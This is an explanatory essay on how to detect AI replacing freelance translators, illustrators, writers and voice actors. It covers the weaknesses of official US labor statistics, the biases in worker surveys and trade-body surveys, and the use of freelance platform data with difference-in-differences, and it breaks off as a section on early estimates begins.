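# Early signs of AI job substitution: using worker accounts, freelance platforms and niche markets to forecast economic impact

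## What is an early labor signal, and why not wait for official statistics?

An early labor signal is evidence of a change in demand for some kind of work that arrives before official statistics can confirm it. Economists have become interested in these signals because of generative AI, software that produces text, images and speech on request. Since these tools became widely available in 2022, translators, illustrators, voice actors and freelance writers have reported losing work to them, and researchers have looked for the same losses in the records of freelance websites and in figures from small specialist markets. Official statistics are slow to show whether these workers are right, and they cover these four trades poorly because governments designed their labor surveys around people who have one main job and usually an employer.

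Suppose a translator in Ohio works from home, translating German technical manuals into English. One agency in Chicago supplies 60 percent of her income. In March 2024 the agency starts translating the manuals with a language model. It offers her post-editing work, correcting the machine's drafts, which usually pays less than translating from scratch. She declines, and the agency stops sending her work.

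### Where her loss would appear

The best-known figure, the monthly count of payroll jobs, does not change. According to its *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds this count from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and leaves out the self-employed. Her work was never in the count because she was not on the payroll of the agency she invoiced.

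Most other federal sources also miss her, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a review by the research organization Equitable Growth. Data on unemployment insurance claims come out weekly, but independent contractors are generally not eligible for the insurance. Employers' quarterly wage records reach researchers after four to six months, cover only employees, and list each worker's industry but not their occupation. Larger employers must give notice of mass layoffs, but those notices don't include contractors. Her loss does appear in tax records, because clients report what they pay contractors on form 1099, so her reported income for 2024 falls. But researchers may wait a year or more for those records, which don't show why her income fell.

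That leaves the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. It interviews people rather than employers, so it could reach her. But BLS counts a person as employed if she did any paid work in the survey week, including work in her own business. Since she still has other clients, the survey would record her shorter hours but still count her as an employed translator. If she loses those clients too and applies for jobs, it counts her as an unemployed translator. If she stops looking, it no longer counts her in the labor force or the unemployment rate. If she takes a job as a teaching assistant in a school, it counts her as employed in that occupation, because it classifies people by their main job, according to the bureau's archived *Technical Documentation*.

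A staff translator at the same agency would be more likely to show up in official statistics, because the yearly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) count employees by occupation. Even so, her dismissal might take three years to register there because of how the survey is designed.

### Substitution, augmentation and the missing cause

None of these sources records why the work went away. The agency's decision is a case of substitution, in which clients or employers use AI in place of paid human work. If the agency had changed nothing and the translator had used the model herself to finish a three-day manual in one day, that would be augmentation, in which workers use AI to do their own work. Augmentation can lower demand for workers as well as raise it. If every translator works three times as fast and clients want only twice as much text, the trade needs a third fewer hours,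 even though no client has replaced a translator with AI.

Attribution is the judgment that AI caused a loss of work. The Chicago agency may have lost the German manufacturer whose manuals it handled, or it may have found cheaper translators abroad and blamed AI because that was easier to tell the translator in Ohio. Choosing among these explanations requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to her work without the AI tool. Researchers can't observe this, so they estimate it, typically by following similar workers whom the tool affected less. The estimate is less reliable when those workers are less similar to her.

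The same gap exists at the scale of an industry. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, gives the example of a reader who learns that the tech sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year. That figure does not mean that coding agents displaced 57,000 software developers. Monthly data record a change but not its cause, so economists often wait for more data before they try to isolate one.

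Economists also distinguish leading indicators, which turn before the thing they help to forecast, from lagging indicators, which turn after it. New claims for unemployment insurance usually rise before a recession. The unemployment rate tends to lag, because firms cut hours and freeze hiring before they dismiss people, and are slow to hire again afterwards. An early labor signal may be a leading indicator, or it may just be a faster measurement. If companies drop their freelancers first and their staff a year later, a fall in freelance work is a leading indicator for staff jobs. If they keep their staff, the same fall is a prompt measurement of freelance work but doesn't help forecast staff jobs. Much of the disagreement about the early evidence is over which of these is happening, and evidence on freelancers alone cannot settle it.

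### How OEWS counts employees

For OEWS, BLS asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. It samples from a list of about 8.7 million establishments that file unemployment insurance reports, according to the bureau's handbook chapter on the survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. Twice a year, BLS draws a panel of 186,000 to 189,000 establishments and requests their staffing as of the payroll that includes 12 May or 12 November. It then combines six panels, collected over three years, into one estimate covering about 1.1 million establishments.

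The Bureau of Labor Statistics pools survey answers to get enough of them for small occupations and small places, and pooling works well for that purpose. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reported 51,560 employees working as interpreters and translators, with a relative standard error of 2.7 percent, which is low for such a small occupation.

Official occupational statistics are slow to reflect change. The newest estimates, which BLS published in May 2026, combine panels from November 2022 to May 2025, according to the bureau's *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*. One panel in six therefore describes payrolls from 12 November 2022, about two and a half weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BLS updates each establishment's total headcount to recent levels, so the estimates will reflect a translation agency shrinking, but the data on the agency's mix of occupations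 goes out of date.

Suppose that in the summer of 2024 every employer of translators cut 30 percent of them and replaced them with the same number of other staff. Two of the six survey panels in the May 2025 estimate postdate the cut, so if the panels counted equally, the estimate would show a fall of about 10 percent. The full 30 percent would not appear until the May 2027 estimate, which on the present schedule BLS would publish in 2028. Data from an individual firm can be even more out of date, because BLS does not sample an establishment again until five more panels have passed. An agency that answered in November 2022 could not be chosen again before November 2025.

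BLS has long warned about this, writing in an archived version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pooling "limits the usefulness of OES data for time series analysis" (OES was the survey's earlier name). California's labor department also cautions in its guide *OEWS Wages* that three years of observations are less likely to capture year-to-year changes.

OEWS also excludes the self-employed, owners and partners in unincorporated firms, and household workers. About a third of sampled establishments do not respond. BLS models the staffing of each of these, and of each establishment it did not sample, from roughly ten similar establishments that responded.

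### How the CPS counts people

The CPS, by contrast, includes the self-employed and produces results within weeks, but its sample size is a weakness. According to the BLS *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, while the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. Over the last 15 years, the response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

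The Current Population Survey (CPS) also has smaller problems, some of which affect freelancers in particular. According to the Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, one person generally answers for everyone in the household, so a spouse may decide whether three hours of proofreading made a translator "employed". The main tables count someone who teaches by day and translates at night as a teacher. Interviewers also collected no CPS data for October 2025, during the federal government shutdown. The Michigan labor market service MILMI warns that 2025 averages therefore cover eleven months and are not strictly comparable with earlier years.

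### The codes that hold the four trades

Both surveys sort people using the Standard Occupational Classification, a federal list of occupation codes. None of the four trades has its own code. The table lists employee counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) beside labor force figures from its *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The labor force figures include the self-employed and people looking for work.

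| Trade | Code and official title | Employees, OEWS, May 2025 | Labor force, CPS, 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 27-3091, interpreters and translators | 52,060 | 101,000 |
| Illustrators | 27-1013, fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 11,220 | 317,000 (all artists and related workers) |
| Freelance writers | 27-3043, writers and authors | 47,940 | 256,000 |
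| Voice actors | 27-2011, actors | 55,000 | 59,000 |

The writers' row shows most clearly how much OEWS leaves out, because five times as many people call writing their main occupation as employers report having on staff. The occupation code for writers also combines novelists with people who write product descriptions, two groups whose exposure to AI surely differs.

Illustrators are harder to track in official statistics. OEWS groups them with painters and sculptors, and the CPS puts them in a larger group that also includes art directors and animators. Voice actors have no category of their own. Most are presumably counted as actors, and some who mainly read announcements may be counted as broadcast announcers. Actors had an unemployment rate of 26.8 percent in 2025, but acting work comes in short engagements with gaps between them, so that rate is not evidence of an effect from synthetic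 voices.

Translators have the cleanest occupational code, but even that code includes interpreters, whose work AI affects differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* profile lists schools, hospitals and government among the main employers, where much of the work is interpreting, for example for patients or deaf students. BLS expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow, and projects slow growth for the whole occupation group to 2035. If hospitals hire interpreters while publishers drop translators, the combined count can stay level.

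### How small a trade looks from the unemployment rate

The United States had about 78,300 translator and interpreter jobs in 2023, including self-employment, according to an estimate in the BLS occupational handbook reported by the language-industry news service Slator. Losing a third of those jobs would be a catastrophe for the trade.

A third of 78,300 is 26,100. The labor force averaged 170.8 million people in 2025. Treat each job as one person, and assume that every one of them becomes unemployed and looks for work, which is generous given how many would find some other job or keep a client or two. Then:

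26,100 ÷ 170,800,000 ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points.

The government publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a change of 0.18 points now takes two months of data to reach statistical significance. The loss of 26,100 translators' jobs would raise the rate by about a twelfth of that, and even the disappearance of the entire occupation would add less than 0.05 points. Each respondent in the national sample represents 3,500 people, so the translators' job losses would change the answers of only seven or eight respondents.

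The headline unemployment rate cannot confirm or refute what translators report. Low unemployment is not evidence against AI taking work from translators, or from any other trade of this size.

### How large a fall the CPS could detect

One might hope for more from the CPS if one looks only at translators. Of the 101,000 people in the interpreters' and translators' labor force in 2025, about 4,000 were unemployed, which leaves 97,000 at work. At 3,500 people per respondent, the survey reaches

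97,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 28 working interpreters and translators in a month.

The same division gives about 73 writers in the labor force and 17 actors.

A count of 28 respondents drawn by chance varies by roughly its square root, or about 5.3. Each respondent represents 3,500 people, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance miss, is about 18,400 people. *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (BLS, 2018) gives a more formal method. For a group that is tiny relative to the population, its formula reduces to the square root of the product of the group's size and a constant. That constant is about 3,260 in the bureau's worked example for unemployed men. Using it for translators gives a standard error of 17,800, so the rough method is about right.

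BLS normally uses a 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For a monthly estimate of 97,000, the interval runs from about 67,000 to 127,000.

Detecting a change is harder, because both readings carry error. The survey interviews the same households repeatedly over 16 months, so the bureau's factsheet *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* advises that simple comparisons over time use estimates at least 17 months apart. If n is the number of translators in the first of two such months and m the number in the second, the standard error of the difference is √(3,500 × (n + m)), and the fall n − m must exceed 1.645 times that to be detected. With n at 97,000, m has to drop to about 58,600, a fall of roughly 40 percent, or from 28 respondents to 17. Even a true fall of that size would be detected only about half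 the time, because sampling error can make the measured fall smaller than the true one. The imaginary loss of a third of the trade would more likely than not go undetected.

Averaging over a year would reduce the smallest detectable fall to about 12 percent if each month gave a separate sample, but a household answers up to eight times, so the real threshold is higher. The American Community Survey, a third and larger official survey published yearly, does no better than this ideal case. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* page shows a workforce of 82,700 in 2024, down 0.2 percent on the year, with a margin of 12.1 points either way. The workforce could therefore have shrunk or grown by a tenth in 2024 without contradicting the survey.

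These margins also affect the one official series that seems to show freelancers leaving. BLS puts interpreters and translators at 78,300 jobs in 2023, 32 percent of them self-employed, and 73,900 in 2025, 28 percent self-employed. These figures imply that the number of employees stayed at about 53,200 and the entire drop of 4,400 was among the self-employed, who went from around 25,000 to 20,700. We would expect this pattern if clients were replacing freelancers first. But BLS has to count the self-employed from household data, where 4,400 people amount to little more than one respondent in a month's sample, so the drop is worth noting but far too small to rely on.

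### The case for faster data, and the worry about it

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data, and Yank-Jacobs found other economists who share his urgency. Pedro Serodio, introducing a report on AI and the British labor market, wrote that official statistics are not designed to track how AI shifts individual tasks from month to month. He argued that firms have adopted AI so quickly that aggregate figures may lag far behind its real effects.

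Part of the case for early labor signals rests on the limits of the measures economists have used so far. Common measures of AI exposure break a job into tasks and estimate how many of them AI could speed up by half or more. These estimates cover what AI could do, but finding out whether clients have stopped paying people for those tasks requires separate data.

The other reason not to wait is that people have to make decisions before official statistics are available. A student choosing a translation degree in 2026 cannot consult the employment estimates for 2028. Equitable Growth notes that trade shocks over the past five decades displaced millions of workers while the data and policies for responding were inadequate. BLS treats the declining reliability of the CPS as a problem of timeliness, because policymakers now wait two months for the confidence that one month used to give them. Its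 remedy, a survey that people can answer online, would take about three years to introduce and cost about $60 million a year.

That remedy also illustrates the opposing worry, that data collected quickly are often unreliable. Before BLS puts its questionnaire online, it wants to run the new survey alongside the old one for about 18 months, because people may answer a screen differently from an interviewer, and users of the figures could mistake the change of method for a change in the economy. Private data are rarely checked this carefully. Equitable Growth notes that companies that sell job-posting data typically keep their methods secret, and cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were ghost jobs, which the employer never meant to fill. Postings on a freelance website may also fall because the site raised its fees, and that drop would look the same as one caused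 by AI.

A larger sample reduces chance error but not selection bias, which arises when the people or jobs observed differ from those that are not. For example, ten million postings from one unrepresentative website are still an unrepresentative sample.

This is a strong reason not to read the size of a loss directly from a fast source, but a weaker reason to wait, because waiting helps only if a better number is coming. A better number usually does come for staff jobs in large occupations. BLS revises its quick monthly payroll estimate twice, then corrects it each year against nearly complete unemployment insurance records, a procedure called benchmarking. Over the past decade, that correction has averaged only 0.2 percent. There is no comparable final count for freelance illustrators. Tax records come closest, but total payments to contractors don't separate illustrators from plumbers.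 The early evidence in these trades is often most of the evidence there will be, so it is more useful to study how that evidence errs than to wait.

Early labor signals come in three kinds. Testimony is workers' own accounts of what has happened to their work, told as stories or given in surveys. Platform records are the postings, contracts and earnings logged by freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and hire freelancers. Niche-market data are prices, sales and output from small markets for one kind of work, such as audiobook narration or stock illustration.

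## How far can workers' own accounts be trusted?

Workers' accounts are usually the first evidence available, and people tend either to dismiss them as anecdote or to repeat them as fact. How much they prove depends on how they were collected. Journalists put out calls for stories, researchers interview people they have chosen, and trade bodies run opt-in surveys.

### Stories, interviews and surveys

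In 2025, Brian Merchant, an American technology journalist, asked readers of his newsletter *Blood in the Machine* what AI had done to their work. He published the replies by trade in a series called "AI Killed My Job", with installments on translators, artists and copywriters. A single reply can show that substitution happens if it is well documented, for example by an email in which a client ends a copywriter's contract because a chatbot now writes the client's blog.

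Stories like these can't show how common the losses are. A translator who has kept all their clients has little reason to answer an appeal with that title, so the replies come mostly from people who lost work. If an appeal reaches 10,000 translators and 50 describe lost work, it could be that 500 lost work and one in ten wrote in, or that 5,000 did and one in a hundred wrote in. Collecting 500 stories instead of 50 would not solve this problem, because the number of stories also depends on how many people see the appeal and how angry they are.

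Interviews do better on this point when the researcher asks everyone the same question. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025. They sell design, software, marketing and writing on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Sixteen said AI was replacing freelance work, 21 used it in their own work, and 13 fell into both groups. Merchant's method would probably have missed the 14 who did not describe replacement. As Hasan points out, though, 16 in 30 is not an estimate for Bangladesh. The participants came through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students.

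The interviews do show how a price falls. One participant, whom Hasan calls Sajjad Hossain, described an unwritten rule among his fellow designers that nobody would make a logo for less than five dollars. The rule collapsed, and people now charge one, two or three dollars. Another, Israt Jahan, said that when she asks clients why they have offered less for a design, they tell her they could do it with AI. Others described clients who use AI for the first draft of a design or the first 60 to 70 percent of a software project, then pay a person only for the rest. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports much the same from separate interviews with freelancers, whose clients hire them to correct machine drafts and pay less than they once did for original work. Agreement between the two studies makes the mechanism more believable, but it is weak evidence of how common the mechanism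 is, since only three of Hasan's participants described price pressure directly and four described changed client expectations.

Unlike stories and interviews, opt-in surveys produce percentages. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, asked its 12,500 members "and other authors" about generative AI. It received 787 replies, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*, a reprint of the society's own announcement. Among those who replied, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 and 37 percent respectively said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures are nearly three years old and predate most of the models that translators compete with today, so they are of historical interest,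 as a record that some translators and illustrators were already reporting losing work to generative AI 14 months after ChatGPT appeared.

The 36 percent figure is much harder to interpret. The response rate would have been about 6 percent if every reply had come from a member, but non-members could answer too, so a true response rate can't be calculated.

### The photographers' 58 percent

About 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of the UK's Association of Photographers answered its January 2026 survey on copyright and AI. Of them, 58 percent said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). The survey doesn't show how many of the other 2,400 or so members had lost work.

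That makes 348 photographers who reported a loss, 252 who did not, and 2,400 members about whom the survey gives no information. If none of the silent members had lost work, the true share among members would be

348 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 12 percent.

If all of them had, it would be

(348 + 2,400) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 92 percent.

The range is 80 points wide because 80 percent of members did not reply. In any survey of a known population, the width of the range equals the percentage who did not reply. At a 6 percent response rate like the Society of Authors', a reported 36 percent would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 2 to 96 percent.

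Neither extreme is at all likely. For the true share to be 12 percent, every photographer who had lost work must have replied, against fewer than one in ten of the others. To narrow the range, one has to assume something about how much losing work affects the chance of replying. Let k be the number of times as likely a member who had lost work was to answer as a member who had not. If the true share is p, the share among those who reply is kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.58 and solving gives

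p = 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.42k).

If photographers who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share who had lost work is 41 percent, and if they were three times as likely, it is 32 percent. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they had lost interest in the association, it is 73 percent.

| Assumption about who replied | Share of members who lost work |
|---|---|
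| None | 12 to 92 percent |
| Those who lost work were at least as likely to reply as the rest | 12 to 58 percent |
| They were between one and three times as likely | 32 to 58 percent |
| Neither group was more than twice as likely as the other | 41 to 73 percent |
| Both groups were equally likely | 58 percent, plus or minus about 4 points |

The last row is the usual margin of error, which measures only chance. The figure "58 percent, plus or minus 4" depends on the strongest assumption in the table, but readers who see only that figure aren't told about it.

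A true share between a third and three fifths seems most defensible, though this is a judgment about photographers' motives, not a measurement. People with a grievance against AI are surely more likely to open a questionnaire about it. But this one also covered the use of photographs to train AI models, which angers photographers whether or not they have lost a commission. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that 98.4 percent wanted compensation for past infringement. If anger about training brought in most of the replies, the link between losing work and replying is weaker, and k is closer to 1.

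The denominator is also uncertain, because the 3,000 members include students, photographic assistants, agents and affiliated businesses, according to the Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026). Many of these never had commissions to lose. The share who lost commissions could therefore be higher among working photographers than among all members.

A small follow-up survey would help more than any of these assumptions. The association could pick 200 of the 2,400 members who did not respond at random and phone them until they answered. If 60 of the 200 had lost work, the estimate for the whole membership would be 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 30, or about 36 percent, with a margin of about 5 points either way instead of the current 80-point range.

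Repeating a survey can also help, provided the same kinds of people answer each time. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports that the share of photographers reporting lost work rose from 30 percent in September 2024 to 58 percent in February 2025. Eleven months later it was 58 percent again. A sharp rise followed by no change is odd, since AI kept improving and spreading throughout. One possible explanation is that different kinds of people replied. In early 2025 the UK government was consulting on a change to copyright law that photographers opposed. *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, by the association's chief executive, Isabelle Doran, says the association held a town hall meeting for members and drafted letters for them to send to their members of parliament. A survey sent out during that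 campaign may have drawn an angrier group than the one five months before.

### How the money figures were made

The association also asked photographers how much they had lost. The average rose 142 percent, from £14,400 in the 2025 survey to £34,900 in the 2026 survey. PetaPixel gives the total behind the 2026 average as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure shows that this should read £1.012 million. Dividing that total by the average suggests that only about 29 of the roughly 348 people who said they had lost work supplied an amount. A few large losses could easily move an average of so few answers.

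Doran put the loss for the whole membership at about £43.2 million in 2025, which is exactly the average loss of £14,400 multiplied by 3,000 members. That treats every member as having lost the average amount, although 42 percent of respondents reported no loss. If the average describes only photographers who lost work, and 58 percent of members did, the total is about £25 million. At the lower bound of 12 percent, it is about £5 million. A PhotoWorkout blog post, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*, multiplied the 2026 average in the same way and got £104.7 million.

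It also isn't clear what counts as a loss. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Doran reads out an account from a member whose turnover had dropped by £100,000. Only about £20,000 of that was for the photography, and the rest would have paid for studio equipment, a producer, a stylist and post-production. All of these people lost work, but for this member a survey that asks for "turnover lost" would record a loss about five times as large as one that asks for the photographer's fee.

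The reported fall in licensed images has a similar flaw. The published figure of 65 percent matches the drop in PhotoWorkout's totals, from 1.8 million images to 628,000, but the average per person fell only 54 percent, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing the totals by the averages implies that about 171 people answered this question in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the published fall reflects fewer respondents.

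One result is more credible because it runs against the association's case. Respondents reported that their income had risen by 10 percent over the year, and a year earlier they had reported that turnover was up 21 percent in two years. These averages are compatible with substitution, because photographers who keep their clients may be doing well while others lose theirs, and those who closed their businesses no longer answer the survey. But the averages are hard to reconcile with the press release, which reported that income "is down by 142%". Income can't fall by more than 100 percent unless it turns negative. Average reported losses had risen by 142 percent, and the press release presented this as a fall in income.

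### Surveys by campaigners

The bodies that run these surveys also campaign on the issues they cover. The Society of Authors thanked its respondents for information that would be "invaluable as we continue to lobby Government and industry". The Association of Illustrators, in its questionnaire *AI and the Future of Illustration*, tells illustrators that their answers will inform its campaigning, and adds that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes". More responses reduce chance error but not selection bias. The association does, however, rightly ask illustrators to reply even if AI has not affected them at all, because most collections of testimony lack unaffected workers.

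A campaign group's survey can be honest and still mislead, mainly through the wording of its questions. The Society of Authors asked about past losses and fears separately, and found that 36 percent of translators had lost work while 77 percent believed AI would reduce their future income. Surveys in other trades show similar gaps. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* found that 39 percent of British novelists reported a loss of income and 51 percent expected AI to replace them. An article that quotes only the larger number gives readers workers' fears about the future and leaves out what has already happened to them.

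News reports can also distort survey findings. 80 Level's article on the Society of Authors survey, *A third of translators a quarter of illustrators have lost their jobs*, changed lost work to lost jobs. A translator who loses one commission out of twenty has lost work but still has her job. The Bookseller made the sample sound better defined than it was by describing all 787 respondents as members of the society, leaving out the "other authors". The most careful version was Literary Hub's headline, *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work*, because "think" allows that some may have been wrong about the cause.

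### The 10,000 creators of "Brave New World?"

On 29 January 2026, five UK organizations published a joint report on generative AI called "Brave New World?": the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers, the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' union Equity. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* says the report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, which a reader would naturally take to mean one very large survey.

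The figure of 10,000 creators combines separate surveys that the organizations ran between 2023 and 2025, according to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*. The photographers' press release says the report draws on "recent surveys and published information". So nobody put the same question to all 10,000, and some people may be counted more than once, because an illustrator can belong to two of these organizations and some of them surveyed their members repeatedly. The law firm Wiggin later told its clients, in *AI and Copyright*, that the organizations had "surveyed" 10,000 creators and that 99 percent of them said their work had been scraped without consent. The 99 percent presumably comes from one or more of the earlier surveys, with far fewer respondents.

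Some of the findings are also older than the publication date suggests. Publishers Weekly lists among them that 43 percent of literary translators and 37 percent of illustrators had lost earnings, and that 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had lost commissions. These figures match the Society of Authors' results from January 2024. The same list includes the finding that 86 percent of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, which would mean that translators lost earnings half as often as authors in general. Yet Anna Ganley, the society's chief executive, had told the Lords committee nearly three months earlier that literary translators were "the canaries in the coalmine". She said the 86 percent came from surveying members in 2024 and 2025. The figures probably conflict because the list combines answers to different questions, from different people, in different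 years.

The bodies timed their report around the government's own report on how AI affects the creative industries, due in March 2026. Doran told a meeting of freelance journalists that they had produced it because they were concerned about how the government would portray creators, according to The Freelance's *For the future of humanity*. The musicians' contribution shows how much this political purpose shaped the questions. Its leading figure, reported in Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026), is that 73 percent believe *unregulated* generative AI threatens their ability to earn a living. A musician who wants regulation has reason to agree with that even if she has lost no bookings.

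A survey run by academics isn't part of a campaign, but its results still depend on who answers. In 2024 researchers at Queen Mary University of London and two partner institutes gathered evidence from 335 freelance creative workers, according to the university's *Action needed to protect our creative future*. They worked with four unions, including Equity and the Society of Authors, and the first of their two online surveys drew 151 replies. The study can't serve as a check on the unions' own surveys, because these numbers are too small and the unions' involvement is likely to have influenced who took part.

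### Blaming AI wrongly, and failing to blame it

The range of 12 to 92 percent for the photographers is based on treating every answer as correct. But photographers who say that AI took a commission are inferring the cause, often from very little evidence. Sajjad Hossain, who saw the price of logos collapse, blamed first inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI and template websites such as Canva. A one-question survey would have recorded him only as a designer who lost work to AI. When Israt Jahan's clients say they could do the job with AI, they may mean it, or they may just want a discount.

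Workers can just as easily lose work to AI without knowing it. If a company starts generating its own product pictures without telling the photographer it used to hire, the photographer notices only a drop in bookings. Surveys that ask "have you lost work to AI?" miss these losses.

These errors can be combined in one formula. Let t be the true share of respondents who lost work to AI. Suppose a fraction s of them know it, and a fraction f of everyone else wrongly believe it happened to them. The share who report losing work to AI will then be s × t + f × (1 − t). If s is 90 percent and f is 40 percent, a reported share of 58 percent means a true share of 36 percent. If s is 70 percent and f is 20 percent, the same reported share means a true share of 76 percent. I know of no survey in these trades that has measured s or f, so even the direction of the bias is unknown.

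Pride, as well as ignorance, may lead workers to underreport their own losses to AI. Of Hasan's 16 participants who said AI was replacing freelance work, 11 said this was happening outside their own work, to beginners, basic tasks or other fields. A web developer said AI had done great harm to graphic design and content writing while web work remained in high demand. Hasan interprets such answers as a kind of insurance, since people who believe AI replaces only the unskilled can protect themselves by learning to use it.

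Interviews and surveys may miss the workers hit hardest, because those workers may have already left the field. Hasan interviewed only freelancers with an active profile on a platform, at least three finished projects and more than $300 in earnings, which excluded anyone who had given up. Sajjad Hossain had left graphic design for academic writing because the basic design work had gone. A survey of graphic designers would have missed him, and his departure would have made the remaining designers look better off. Trade bodies have the same problem, because a photographer who closes her studio probably stops paying her subscription.

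### What only workers can see

The best argument for using workers' accounts is that they record things nobody else writes down. Hasan's interviews include the minimum price designers had agreed on, the prices they charged after that agreement collapsed, and the words a client used to justify a lower offer. In Israt Jahan's case, clients' belief that they could use AI was enough to lower the price, whether or not they used it. Records of AI use would miss this loss, and so would an AI exposure score, which estimates what the technology can do, not what clients think it can do. Doran reported that some photographers now have to pitch against an AI proposal. If a photographer wins such a pitch by cutting her fee, employment statistics show no change.

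Workers also know some facts much better than others. A translator has invoices showing what an agency paid her per word in 2022 and what it pays now, and she knows the date of her last job. She is far less sure why the jobs stopped, and she has no special knowledge of how many other translators are in the same position. It makes sense to trust workers' accounts most on prices and dates, less on causes, and least on how widespread the losses are. The surveys above mostly ask about causes, while the press mostly reports on the extent of the losses.

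This suggests a better questionnaire than the ones the trade bodies used. It would first ask every member for last year's income from each of her three largest clients, and for her rate for a standard job now and two years earlier. Only then would it ask whether she thinks AI had anything to do with any change. Members who had lost no income could answer it as easily as those who had, and researchers could check the figures against invoices.

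Hasan proposes two checks that don't depend on workers' memories. The first is to track the price clients offer for the same kind of task over time, which would show whether logo prices have fallen beyond one circle of designers. The second is to track the share of jobs that go to new accounts, which would show whether beginners are being shut out, as the interviewees believe. Freelance platforms hold the records for both.

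## What do freelance platforms show, and how are their data turned into estimates?

Hasan's checks need a record of what clients offered and whom they hired, and freelance platforms keep both to operate. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes the process on Freelancer.com. A client posts a job with a budget, freelancers with matching skills bid on it, and the site ranks the bids, partly by the bidders' past reviews. The client then picks a bid or leaves the job unfilled. Upwork works similarly, but clients can also search freelancers' profiles and invite someone directly.

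A finished job on a freelance platform leaves a record of the post, the bids, the contract, the payment and the freelancer's posted hourly rate. Researchers usually treat posts as a measure of demand and bids as a measure of supply, while contracts and earnings depend on both. These measures can change separately. If posts fall while bids hold steady, for example, freelancers face more competition for each job.

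Freelance platform records reflect changes in demand quickly because the jobs are short. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) studied a platform where about half the posts were for work of three weeks or less, so many clients decide again every few weeks whether to pay a person. An employer with a staff writer makes that decision far less often. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that a staff job also includes many tasks, such as meetings and email, and AI may take over some of them without the job disappearing.

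### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a platform carries 100 writing posts a week before ChatGPT and 65 a year later. The missing 35 are not all ChatGPT's doing, since clients may have cut their spending on everything. So a researcher looks for work that the tool should not affect, say manual work, and finds that those posts fell from 100 to 93. She assumes that without ChatGPT writing would have fallen by the same 7 percent, to 93. Writing actually stands at 65, which is 28 posts short, and

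28 ÷ 93 ≈ 30 percent.

This is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. The comparison group is used to estimate what would have happened without the tool. This assumes that writing and manual work would have moved in parallel if the tool had never appeared, though they need not be alike. Researchers check whether the two moved together before the launch, and some rerun the calculation with a false launch date, which should show no effect. Neither check can show whether the two would have stayed parallel after the real launch without the tool.

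The table gives four invented histories that all produce the same platform records, with writing at 65 and manual work at 93, and so the same estimate of 30 percent.

| What really happened | Writing posts without AI | True effect on writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI affected only writing | 93 | 30 percent fall |
| AI also took the seven missing manual posts | 100 | 35 percent fall |
| AI created eight new manual posts, such as video editing for clients who now publish more | 85 | 24 percent fall |
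| Companies cut marketing budgets, which hit writing but not manual work | 80 | 19 percent fall |

Workers who switch occupations can also bias the comparison. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. If many displaced writers move into the comparison group, each person there wins fewer contracts, and a study that counts contracts per person will understate the writers' loss.

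### The first estimates, from 2021 to 2023

The best-known estimates use data that end in 2023, so they show only how clients reacted to the first version of ChatGPT and the first popular image generators.

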